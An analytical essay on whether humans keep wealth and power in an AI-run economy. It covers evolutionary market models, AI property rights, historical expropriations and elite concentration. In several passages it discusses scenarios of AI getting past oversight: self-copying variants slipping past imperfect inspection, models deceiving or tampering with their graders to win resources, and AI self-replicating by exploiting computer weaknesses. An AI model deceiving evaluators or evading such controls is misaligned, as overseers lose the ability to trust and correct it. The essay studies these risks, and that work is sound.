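Human owners could grow richer and still be able to buy less of anything in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose in step with the whole economy, it would be about 4,000 times its original level after twelve doublings. A person with 34 times their original wealth could then buy less than a hundredth of the land they could have bought at the start. People who already owned a house and a field could stay in them, as the Swedish magnates did, but renters would have to bid against machines.

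## Would market competition keep machines working for people?

People could own every machine in the economy and still receive almost nothing if the machines spent nearly all their time building more machines. Competition normally prevents that kind of waste. A bakery that kept buying ovens and never sold any bread would run out of money, and another firm would take over its premises. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) found that prices can also prevent this waste among self-copying machines if buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do, but eventually fail to prevent it if buyers know only approximately.

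### A market for machines that copy themselves

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods, which stand for everything people want. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce output, and each unit of output can become one unit of either new hardware or consumption goods. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so the economy must replace all of it every round. The supply of electricity is always 1 unit, because natural resources are limited. People own the firms and the electricity, and live on the income from both.

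Let *F*(*H*, *E*) be the total output from *H* units of hardware and *E* units of electricity. People receive what remains after firms replace the hardware, which is *F*(*H*, 1) − *H*. The table shows this amount for the simple formula *F*(*H*, *E*) = 3*HE*/(*H* + *E*).

| Hardware | Total output | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.54 |
| 1.50 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
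| 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

People do best with about 0.73 units of hardware, which leaves them about 0.54 units of goods. Beyond that point, replacing extra hardware uses more goods than the hardware adds to output. At 2 units, replacing the hardware takes everything the economy makes.

Ely and Szentes then add AI. A machine is one unit of hardware plus the software that runs it, and a single number, *h*, describes the software. The machine makes *h* copies of itself before it makes anything for people, and it installs its own software in every copy. A firm buys the machine at the market price, decides how much electricity to give it, and sells whatever it makes, but the firm cannot change *h*.

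In the best outcome, every machine has *h* = 1. Each makes about 1.73 units a round. One unit replaces the machine and the other 0.73 go to people. Competition drives firms' profits to zero, so people pay for everything they consume by selling electricity.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.1. A population is evolutionarily stable if no small group of such variants can outgrow it. Whether the best outcome is stable depends on what buyers can see.

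### What buyers can see

If buyers can read the software, each type of machine has its own price, and the variant's price can fall to zero. Running a machine with *h* = 1.1 at the usual rate yields 0.63 units of consumption goods and uses electricity worth 0.73. If its copies sell for nothing, the firm loses 0.1 by running it, so the firm leaves it switched off and the variant dies out.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If the variant sold for 1, the same price as a standard machine, firms would earn as much from extra copies as from goods for people, and the variant would spread. Ely and Szentes exclude it by setting a price of zero for every machine that makes more than one copy. For variants that make only slightly more than one copy, the price has to be very close to zero. In the example, a machine that makes 1.01 copies is worth running if each copy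 sells for more than about 0.01. Such low prices are plausible, though, because a buyer would lose money on the variant at any positive price below 1.

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell for the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. Each standard machine leaves one successor per round, and each variant leaves 1.1. If there is initially one variant for every thousand standard machines, the two become equally common after about 73 rounds.

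People would notice little for most of that time. If firms put every machine to work, consumption would be only about 2 per cent lower after 50 rounds. It would be down by more than half by the time the two types were equally common, and below 1 per cent of its original level ten rounds later.

A surplus of a tenth of a copy can leave people with nothing because it builds up from round to round. The electricity supply stays the same, so each machine gets less electricity and makes less. The number of machines stops rising at 2, when each has just enough electricity to replace itself. No variant can outgrow the rest at that point, because no machine can make more than one copy. The machines-only outcome is therefore stable, and Ely and Szentes prove that it is the only stable one. In that outcome, people still own all the electricity, but it sells for nothing.

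Each round lasts for the working life of a machine. If machines last five years, 73 rounds take 365 years, which gives people a long time to respond. Software that produced a new version of itself every six months would complete 73 rounds in under 37 years.

### When inspection is nearly perfect

Ely and Szentes consider an intermediate case the most realistic. In this case, buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many copies the seller's machine made, and the price of the copies can depend on that measurement. The machines-only outcome is still the only stable one, however small the measurement error.

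Suppose the error is never more than 0.1, and firms scrap every copy with a reading above 1.1, the harshest response in the model. Standard machines give readings between 0.9 and 1.1, so only variants are scrapped. A variant that makes 1.01 copies gets a reading above 1.1 only when the error exceeds 0.09. If errors become steadily rarer towards the limit, that happens about once in 200 rounds. On average the variant leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, surviving copies, so it spreads. A variant that makes 1.05 copies is detected one time in eight and dies out.

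Variants that make only a few extra copies of themselves survive because their risk of detection shrinks faster than their advantage does. If a variant makes half as many extra copies, its advantage halves but its risk falls to a quarter. So no matter how precise the measurement is, some variant will make few enough extra copies to gain more than it loses.

The proof that the best outcome is unstable depends on an assumption about how errors are distributed. For a very slight variant, the gain per extra copy is 1 minus the density of errors at the limit, a measure of how common the largest possible errors are. Ely and Szentes assume that this density changes smoothly, so it must fall to zero at the limit, and the gain is positive. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely instead, the 1.01 variant would be detected one time in twenty, leave about 0.96 surviving copies and die out. Every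 other variant that makes extra copies would also die out, so the best outcome would be stable against them.

Assuming smooth errors is reasonable for measurements of output, since very large errors are usually rarer than small ones. The assumption fits poorly when a check compares a machine's software with an approved version digit by digit, because a variant either passes or fails. That check would catch copying errors but would not show that the approved version was good for people.

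The theorem also leaves out how quickly the takeover happens. With errors of up to 0.1, the 1.01 variant is close to the fastest that can spread, and it needs about 1,400 rounds to grow from a thousandth as many as the standard machines to match them in number. If the measurement were ten times as precise, the fastest variant would need about 138,000 rounds. "Even slightly imperfect" is therefore correct about where the market ends up, but very good monitoring could delay that outcome for so long that it wouldn't matter in practice.

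Another assumption is that buyers pay the same price for every machine with a reading in the normal range, because they expect all such machines to be standard, even though variants more often have readings near the top. In the example, a rule that scrapped the 1 per cent of standard machines with the highest readings would also scrap about 3 per cent of the 1.01 variants, which would be enough to make the variant die out. But no single firm gains by scrapping machines it believes are sound, so someone would have to impose the rule. A later section considers inspection as a policy.

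### What the model takes for granted

The model depends on machines passing on their own software. Today, when a robot arm helps build other robot arms, the manufacturer installs their software, usually from a master copy, so a fault that develops in one arm does not pass to the arms it builds. A fault in the master copy would reach every new machine at once, but that would be a design failure, not natural selection. Ely and Szentes use self-copying as a loose stand-in for any AI-run production that helps AI spread, such as using AI to train new AI. Inheritance in these cases is less exact than copying a file, and people can step in between versions.

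The basic model also doesn't let firms scrap surplus machines. Ely and Szentes note that free disposal would not change the result in substance, and the example supports them, although consumption falls more gradually. If every machine made 1.1 copies, firms would scrap one in eleven and people would still consume about 0.47. Consumption would be about 0.10 if every machine made two copies, and zero if every machine made three. Scrapping machines at random would not stop the next variant, because it would still leave more survivors than the others. Recalling only the variants would stop it, but someone would have to be able to identify them.

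Large mutations are easy to detect, since a machine that made two copies of itself and little else would stand out in any of these measurements. The danger in the model comes from small mutations, which leave a machine looking almost exactly right but can add up when many go in the same direction.

People in the model control only the electricity. Ely and Szentes regard this as a best case because people can unplug any machine. Yet in the machines-only outcome, people keep supplying all their electricity and get nothing in return. Real owners would have nothing to lose by cutting it off. But halving the supply would only halve the number of machines, and people would still consume nothing.

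People would do better to find one machine they knew was standard. With free electricity, its owner could make consumption goods and sell them at a profit. Ely and Szentes use this reasoning to rule out the machines-only outcome when software is transparent. The trap therefore lasts only while nobody can build or recognise a trustworthy machine. Engineers who had kept old designs and knew how to use them could probably escape it, but they might not be able to if their skills had disappeared after decades of delegation.

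### Firms that pay nothing to people

Competition could have a similar effect on firms even if every machine did exactly what its firm wanted. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) explores this in a thought experiment about an economy in which governments leave markets alone. Firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, which are what remains of their output after they pay wages, taxes and investors and replace worn-out equipment. The firms that retain the most therefore come to dominate.

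Payments to households are one of the costs a firm could cut. Pueyo argues that firms paying profits to households would probably lose to firms that have no effective owners or that belong to other firms. Firms would still pay dividends to each other, but these cancel out across the economy, so none of the money would reach people, and the wealthy would be no safer than anyone else. This outcome, in which no one rules, could arise even if all the software worked correctly.

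Firms that reinvest all their output could pull ahead quickly. In the economy of robots and tools, if two firms start at the same size and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half its output, the first is 35 times as large as the second after ten years.

But the firm that pays out half has also grown, to about 29 times its original size. It is harmed only if the larger firm takes something it needs, such as land, electricity or customers. Competition for scarce resources could therefore force owners to reinvest, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Where resources are plentiful, owners who spend profits end up with a smaller share of the wealth but can stay in business.

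Pueyo's argument also better supports the claim that competition favors reinvestment than the claim that it favors firms without owners. A firm that reinvested all its profits would grow just as fast with human shareholders as without them. An ownerless firm also needs a founder who will put up money and expect nothing back, and it cannot raise more by selling shares. Allowing companies to have no human members might solve the legal problem of ownerless firms, but they would still need this funding. However, if shareholders could never take a dividend without their firm failing, they would be owners in little more than name.

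### Breeding or natural selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI over people. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* summarises his argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many successors they leave, and successors must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Selection would then tend to produce AI that protects itself, gathers resources and seeks power, because altruism evolves only under special circumstances.

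Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are too easy to meet. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced animals that obey people. The more an intelligent designer directs the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidents, and they borrow good ideas from rival systems, which mixes lines of descent. They can also select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between firms need not favour selfish machines, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky.

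The breeding comparison fits present-day AI well, but the aviation comparison is less reassuring about a machine economy. A plane crash is visible and costs the manufacturer and the airline a lot of money. If a machine makes an average of 1.01 copies of itself instead of one, there is no accident, and its owner may never find out.

A dispute over this comparison ran through 2026. In April, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguished two settings in which AI might evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce and by what criteria. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and tends to produce cheats and parasites. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that harm does not require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus has no mind yet manipulates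 the mammals it infects.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeding would keep AI tame. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which may also make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control, whereas breeding sheep for wool does not make them better at escaping. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, the systems that evade it will leave the most descendants, much as bacteria that resist an antibiotic survive it and multiply.

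Boudry replied in a commentary that AI was still fully domesticated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry granted this in *What Does AI Want?* but pointed out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry also argued that deception by current AI does not serve the AI's own interests, because a model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

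Boudry's point about breeders is weaker for AI than for dogs, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, which a dog cannot do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The point about interests is also weaker than it seems. The variants in Ely and Szentes's market want nothing, but they take over anyway because their software happens to lead to more copies. If developers keep the models that score best, and some models score well by misleading the people who grade them, deception can spread even if it serves no one.

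*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this possibility. Each AI program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to them. Fitness need not rise over time, because a program can design worse successors. Faithful copying again makes selection effective. Fitness approaches the highest level any reachable design can attain if such a limit exists and every program has at least a small fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself exactly.

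Suppose people give out computing power according to their own judgement, and a program can earn it by being useful or by deceiving them. An honest program scores 10 for usefulness, while a rival scores 9 for usefulness and 3 for deception. The rival's total of 12 earns it 20 per cent more computing power than the honest program in each generation. If it started with a thousandth as many copies, it would catch up in about 38 generations. Harris assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently and shows that, with locked copies, selection then pushes both as high as they can go.

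Harris suggests rewarding objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human impressions. Programs might still cheat on the task, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This advice is provisional because the model leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to people's behaviour. It also transfers poorly to a machine economy, where tonnes of steel are easy to count but do not show whether the steel went into hospitals or more steelworks. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find that when AI directs its own improvement towards a wrong target, searching harder only makes it reach that target sooner.

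### When would breeding turn into natural selection?

An article from Human Progress explains that biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam. By this standard, the robots of 2026 are fully domesticated, because people decide how many to build and what software to install.

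Software can escape more easily than robots can. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They say this is not yet evolution but could lead to it. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI reproducing in the wild could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It is harder to imagine a steelworks escaping human control, because it would need ore, land, electricity and imported chips, and people nearby would notice it growing.

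The people who breed machines could lose control of the machine economy even if no machine escapes. A farmer who can stay in business only by selling the heaviest animals will breed for weight, whatever their temperament. Breeding turns into natural selection when machines pass on their own traits, those traits affect how many successors they leave, and people can't or won't stop the machines they dislike. In Ely and Szentes's market, firms control the electricity but can't see the trait that matters. In Pueyo's economy, shareholders may see that a firm pays them nothing, but a firm that paid them would lose to its rivals.

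Regulators would need to know when AI was nearing this line. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use until someone turns it into measurable limits. Lo and Zhao offer theoretical limits of this kind and test Butler's expectation that machines would treat people kindly as long as the machines needed them.

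In this model, an AI system that helps people gives up some of its own growth, which usually puts it at a disadvantage. Any general benefit to people doesn't offset this, because selfish systems benefit too. But systems that share the same software or data centres can all fail together, and some then need people to restore them. If people restore mainly the helpful ones, helping works as insurance against such failures. A family of systems in which some members help people can then grow faster in the long run than one in which none do.

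Suppose that helping reduces growth by 5 per cent and that a shared failure occurs in one generation in fifty. If people restored every helpful system and no selfish one, and machines could not restore themselves, selection would favour a family in which 40 per cent of members helped. If people chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, that share would fall to 28 per cent, and below about 78 per cent accuracy it would be zero.

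Self-repair also weakens the insurance. With 90 per cent accuracy, helping disappears once the machines' capacity to restore themselves reaches about 23 per cent of people's. Selection could therefore stop favouring helpful machines long before they were self-sufficient. These figures come from a simple formula with invented inputs, so they show how sharp the thresholds can be, but not where the real ones are. People could also pay systems for helping in normal times, and if the payment covered the cost of helping, selection would favour systems that always helped.

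But checking which systems deserve support takes effort, and each person does better by leaving it to others, just as small shareholders do better by leaving others to monitor managers. Lo and Zhao find that the checking dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally. Harsh penalties do not solve the problem either, since Lo and Zhao show that, where evaluation is poor, very strong penalties can favour systems that merely look helpful or that evade control.

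## Would machines have reason to respect human property?

Competition could leave people with nothing even if courts enforced all their property rights. Machines strong enough to ignore the courts could also expropriate people, that is, take their property without agreed payment. People who did no work and had left their defence to machines would seem an easy target.

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that machines would have a selfish reason to leave people's property alone if they owned property themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He regards secure property as a rule that every owner relies on, including a machine that owned shares or computers. If such a machine helped to seize all human wealth, it would show every other machine that the rule no longer held, and its own property might be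 seized next. Even if it weren't, other owners would work and invest less for fear of losing what they made, so the machine would find less to buy.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. But Alaskans also do useful work, and other Americans think of them as people like themselves. In a machine economy, people would do no work, and machines might feel no kinship with them.

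### Retirement, trade and the fear of being next

The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier case for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices and safety from theft, and cares little how the locals answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should judge very capable robots the same way. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues that contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep specific loyalties would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AI will always have good values.

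*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that AI that shared people's values would in principle do far more for them than AI that only traded with them. That is true, but Hanson's claim is about which kind of AI is easier to achieve. A bigger gap in his argument is that it gives the robots little reason to keep applying the same law to people as to themselves.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade would give machines a reason to respect human property. They begin with present law, under which a company owns its AI. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want to replace it. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, so each side does best by striking first.

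Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a game scored in points. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, but neither can trust the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Even if each trade then earned each side only 3 points, after 1,667 trades both would have more than the 5,000 points from a successful surprise attack.

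An expected total from trade of just over 5,000 points is not quite enough for peace, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is expected to yield 5,100 points in total, attacking is still better for a side that is less than 91 per cent sure that the other won't attack. If the expected total is 10,000, trading is better as long as the chance that the other side won't attack is above one in six. Trade must also be likely to last, because the expected total would stay below 5,000 if each trade had more than a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last.

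In the long run, people would sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at everything, but is short of chips. It can't search for primes with the computing it uses to steer repair robots, so it may pay people to look after its servers. If it were short of energy instead, it would do the repairs itself, since people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. Their argument therefore applies better to the years when machines still need workers than to a fully automated economy, where land and sunlight eventually limit growth.

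Assadi argues that even if people did no useful work and lived entirely off what they owned, machines would leave their property alone for fear of setting a precedent for seizing it.

Assadi also differs from the others in expecting property rights to improve alignment. Hanson thinks values matter little if the law is good, and Salib and Goldstein take the degree of alignment as given. Assadi argues that if AI systems could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only if its AI chose to hand over some of its earnings, so the company would have to build AI that wanted to share them. The company would bear the whole loss if its AI kept everything, whereas at present it bears only part of the danger that its AI might rebel.

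In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan objected that a company able to make AI give up its wages could presumably make it do anything else, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi answered that the first systems might be easy to align but later ones could drift away from human aims, and people would need another safeguard by then. He added that if alignment proved hard from the start, companies would lose money on AI and build less of it. This incentive seems real but narrow, because it rewards AI that pays its maker, which may not be AI that cares about everyone else.

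### When would seizure pay?

A simple inequality can illustrate what the deterrent requires. Suppose people hold a share *h* of all wealth and machines hold the rest. By seizing human property, machines would gain *h* but lose a fraction *d* of what they already had, through fighting, lost trade and lost trust. Seizure pays when

*h* > *d*(1 − *h*)

| Human share of wealth | Loss needed to deter seizure |
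|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

Dilution therefore makes seizure less tempting, because there is less to take, but it also leaves people less able to resist. Suppose they could destroy 40 cents of machine property for every dollar they lost. The damage would shrink in proportion to the amount seized, so the machines would still gain 60 cents on each dollar. Fear among the machines themselves need not shrink as human holdings do, so human owners would come to depend on it almost entirely.

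Fast growth would help protect human property for a while. In an economy that doubles every year, machines with 95 per cent of the wealth would gain as much from 27 days of growth as from taking the other 5 per cent. If taking it caused an upheaval that stopped growth for a month, it would cost them more than they gained. Once the economy ran short of sunlight and growth slowed, losing a month of growth would matter much less, and any land humans still owned would be more tempting.

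The inequality treats machines as a single owner, but a smaller group might act alone. If machines with 30 per cent of all wealth took the human 5 per cent for themselves, their wealth would grow by 16.7 per cent, so only a larger loss would deter them. The other machines would gain nothing and have cause for alarm, which is why Assadi suggests that machines might police one another.

Machines would have to respect human property very reliably. Filan wondered what would happen if each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, and each seizure made the next more likely. Even if 200 AI systems acted independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 63 per cent.

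### How the deterrent could fail

Assadi names three rules that machines might prefer to the present one. Under the first, a single AI owns everything. An AI that could run the whole economy alone would have no trading partners to scare off and no stronger rival to fear, so only physical resistance could deter it from seizing human property.

Assadi thinks this would take a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. It could happen if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. He thinks AI research may have about an even chance of meeting that condition. But he thinks it would be harder to meet if the supply of chips stayed fixed and AI had to generate all its own data, and he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. If there isn't one, he expects AI, whose abilities are very uneven, to spend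 years working alongside people and to become embedded in their property system.

A second rule would protect only machines that coordinate far better than people. Assadi doubts that even very intelligent machines could act as one. They might hide their strength from each other when bargaining, or be unable to guarantee that they would keep their promises. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might plant a hidden flaw in it. He also points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not take his ice cream. However, Amazon answers to courts and police it does not control.

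Weaker machines might also refuse to cooperate in a seizure. In the interview, Assadi imagined three grades of AI, of which the weakest still did useful work. If the strongest took everything from people because people were useless, the weakest would expect the same treatment once they became obsolete. They might strike, or destroy the computers they ran on before anyone could seize them. Filan replied that the strongest could gain by running copies of themselves on their victims' hardware, which a human conqueror cannot do. Assadi answered that an economy would still need small, cheap models for simple jobs.

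This protection depends on every generation of machines expecting a better one. If a generation knew it would be the last, it would have no successor to fear and no reason to spare the one before. The generation before could foresee that, and would gain nothing by sparing its own predecessors. The same reasoning could apply to each earlier generation, back to the first machines, which would then have no reason to spare people. Assadi thinks changes in the economy might keep making machines obsolete even after technology stopped improving. Uncertainty about which generation was the last would also help, but only if machines thought they had a fair chance of being replaced.

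The third rule, which protects only machines' property, is the most serious threat to the argument. If taking part in a seizure raised a machine's chance of losing everything by ten percentage points, that alone would make *d* 10 per cent, enough to protect people who held 5 per cent of the wealth. If every machine believed that the seizures would stop with humans, the added risk would be close to zero, and *d* would be little more than the cost of the fighting.

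*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an earlier essay on the fear of being next, warns about such a line. An obvious boundary makes it easier for the stronger side to expect support from its own members, and lets those members treat the first seizure as a special case. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and strongly advises against separate laws for humans and robots. State laws that deny personhood to every kind of AI, as in Idaho and Utah, draw the line clearly, though for other reasons.

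Assadi doubts that machines would naturally unite against humans, since most possible divisions of the world never lead to war. If there were a war, both sides might well include people and AI. He thinks that denying rights to all AI would do the most to unite it, and compares this with slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing, such as the massacre of the French in Haiti in 1804. This is a good reason not to give machines a shared grievance. But whatever the law said, people would still be the only large group of owners that did no work and could not be copied.

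### What happened to weaker owners

Assadi's main example of the damage done by seizing property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The state nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade. He cites falls of 80 per cent in industrial output and 40 per cent in the grain harvest. The usual statistics show falls that large only between 1913 and 1921, so they include the effects of the First World War, the revolution and the civil war. The 80 per cent figure also covers only large-scale industry. Industrial output as a whole fell by about 70 per cent.

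Peasants did sow less when the state took their surplus, and farming recovered within a few years after Lenin let them sell it again. That supports Assadi's point about incentives, but the peasants grew the food, while the owners in a machine economy would produce nothing. The Bolsheviks also stayed in power, and from 1929 they seized the peasants' land and livestock, which led to a famine that killed millions. Rulers who care more about control than output may accept a very large *d*.

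The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. He argues that Thomas Jefferson's policy would have left them with smaller, more productive farms, and that Andrew Jackson's decision to expel them was irrational because other Native nations stopped trusting American promises. He draws too sharp a contrast between the presidents. Jefferson's government promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Native title to land in the state, and in 1803 Jefferson wrote of letting Native leaders run into debt so that they would sell land to pay it off.

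By the late 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but Georgia distributed their land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 soldiers began forcing some 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 died. Assadi is right that removal had costs, since the Seminoles in Florida fought it for seven years. But white landowners did not conclude that their own farms were at risk, because everyone could see whose land was being taken and whose was not. A rule that protected only machines' property would draw a similarly clear line.

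Assadi regards the British conquest of Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the conqueror. He stresses the huge gap in technology and says that the Tasmanians had no authorities the British could negotiate with. But George Augustus Robinson negotiated with Aboriginal leaders on behalf of the colonial government, and the last bands fighting in the settled districts gave up at the end of 1831. Once the fighting stopped, the Tasmanians had no way to hold the government to its promises. The government sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died, largely of disease. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive as a community today, many descended from women who lived with seal hunters.

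Many conquerors let some of the people they conquered keep property or rank. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India, and some Aztec royals became Spanish nobles. By Assadi's account, the Mongols considered killing the people of conquered China and turning the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. His argument worked because Chinese farmers produced something to tax, so the example supports Salib and Goldstein's case for trade more than Assadi's case for sparing people who produce nothing.

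Assadi replies that the Tasmanians and the British never shared a legal system, whereas people and AI would have shared one for decades. The difference is real, and it is a reason for a gradual transition. But the Cherokee had treaties and a favourable court ruling, and they were still not safe once their neighbours wanted their land and the president would not protect them.

### Losing property by vote

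Machines might be able to dispossess people legally. Hanson wrote in 2009 that citizens of a democracy might worry about large numbers of newcomers voting to overturn the laws under which they prosper.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could kill nearly all humans without anyone intending it. In this scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and make patient, attentive friends. Many argue persuasively that they are sentient, and more and more places give them human-like rights. AI advisers guide politicians so well that some countries let AI stand for office. By 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators.

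People then become a minority of both consumers and voters. Solar panels and other equipment for machines earn more than crops, so they spread over the farmland. People protest, but they have neither the votes nor the money to stop it, and most of them starve.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and the dates already look too early. In their scenario, robots make up about 2 per cent of the humanoid figures in big cities soon after 2027. A city of 8 million people would need about 160,000 of them, more than four times as many as makers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. The order of events matters more than the dates, because the robots in the scenario pay their makers, much as Assadi hopes, and people still lose their food supply.

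A tax could have the same result without frightening other property owners. Suppose a field yields crops worth $100 a year but would earn $1,000 under solar panels. A 20 per cent tax on the most that land could earn would come to $200. A machine could easily pay that, but the farmer would have to sell. Because the same tax applied to everyone, machines that used their land well would have no reason to see it as a threat. Only obsolete machines with idle land would share the farmer's interest in voting against it.

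Machines could have property rights without the right to vote. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can own property in the United States, though neither can vote in federal elections. Governments seldom tax them into ruin, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on votes for AI. Machines without votes would depend on human voters to leave their property alone, but people would face the same risk if machine voters outnumbered them. Withholding the vote would also not keep AI out of politics, since politicians in the scenario take orders from AI advisers before any AI can stand for election.

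### Rights that keep the peace also build power

An AI that owns nothing cannot pay a fine or lose its savings, so a court can threaten it with little except shutdown, and that threat has little effect if the AI expects its owner to shut it down anyway. Owning property would give it something to lose, so Salib and Goldstein see private rights as the basis for imposing duties on AI, such as a duty not to commit fraud. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers offered the model Claude financial incentives and made donations to a charity of its choice. Letting an AI hold assets in its own name might make such incentives more stable.

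The same rights would let machines accumulate wealth. Assadi expects AI to own most property eventually, almost regardless of what people do, because it will earn higher wages and invest them. But an AI can keep its wages only if the law or its owner lets it, so these rights would cause much of the change he treats as inevitable. His personal estimate of the risk of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AI has property rights, and perhaps twice that if it does not. Both figures assume that there are many AI systems of differing ability.

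Salib and Goldstein would withhold from AI the rights to reproduce, to improve itself and to keep its affairs private, since each could let AI gain strength quickly or unseen. In a machine economy, the right to reproduce would be hard to separate from ordinary property rights. An AI that could buy a robot factory and the computers to run the robots would have most of what it needed to multiply. For the restriction on reproduction to be meaningful, the law would also have to limit what machines could own.

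Proposals also differ on whether people should keep the power to switch such systems off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that they could, because existing law already balances rights against each other and sets procedures for overriding them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI inalienable ownership of its software and of the computing power it needs to exist, partly to protect AI systems from each other. That might reassure the machines more, but it would weaken the threat of shutdown and prevent fines from taking their most important assets.

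Property rights would also be hard to withdraw. If people let machines own property for twenty years and then took it back because the machines had grown too rich, that would be expropriation. The machines would learn that the rule protecting property did not cover theirs, at a time when they might be strong enough to act on it.

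## Would the real governing class be the people who own the machines?

Even if the machines were obedient and took nothing for themselves, some people would own far more of them than others, and most might own none. The large shareholders could then be the governing class, as great landowners once were. But their shares would be worth something only while someone enforced their ownership rights, so they would also have to control the government or stay on good terms with it.

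### How an elite could stop needing other people

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a small elite could end up with nearly all economic and political power even if AI never escapes human control. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for. He identifies three "amplifiers" that could bring it about, each under different conditions.

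Economic concentration also increases the owners' power. Governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, finance them, and guard their secrets. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies buy up power suppliers, chipmakers and the businesses that use their AI.

Customers who have reorganised around AI would also be easy to exploit. Suppose a haulage firm spends $10 million a year on staff, and an AI company offers to do the same work for $4 million. The firm accepts and dismisses its staff. If rebuilding its old workforce would now cost $14 million a year, the AI company can raise its price to almost that much, as long as the haulage firm can afford it.

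This works only if no rival sells similar AI for $4 million. Carvalho therefore expects concentration only if advanced AI remains expensive to build and hard to copy. He became less certain that it would after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. If anyone can run advanced AI, a company cannot coerce a firm or a country by threatening to cut off access. Some concentration might remain, because large platforms that use AI could take the profits instead, or governments could restrict advanced AI to a few approved companies for security reasons.

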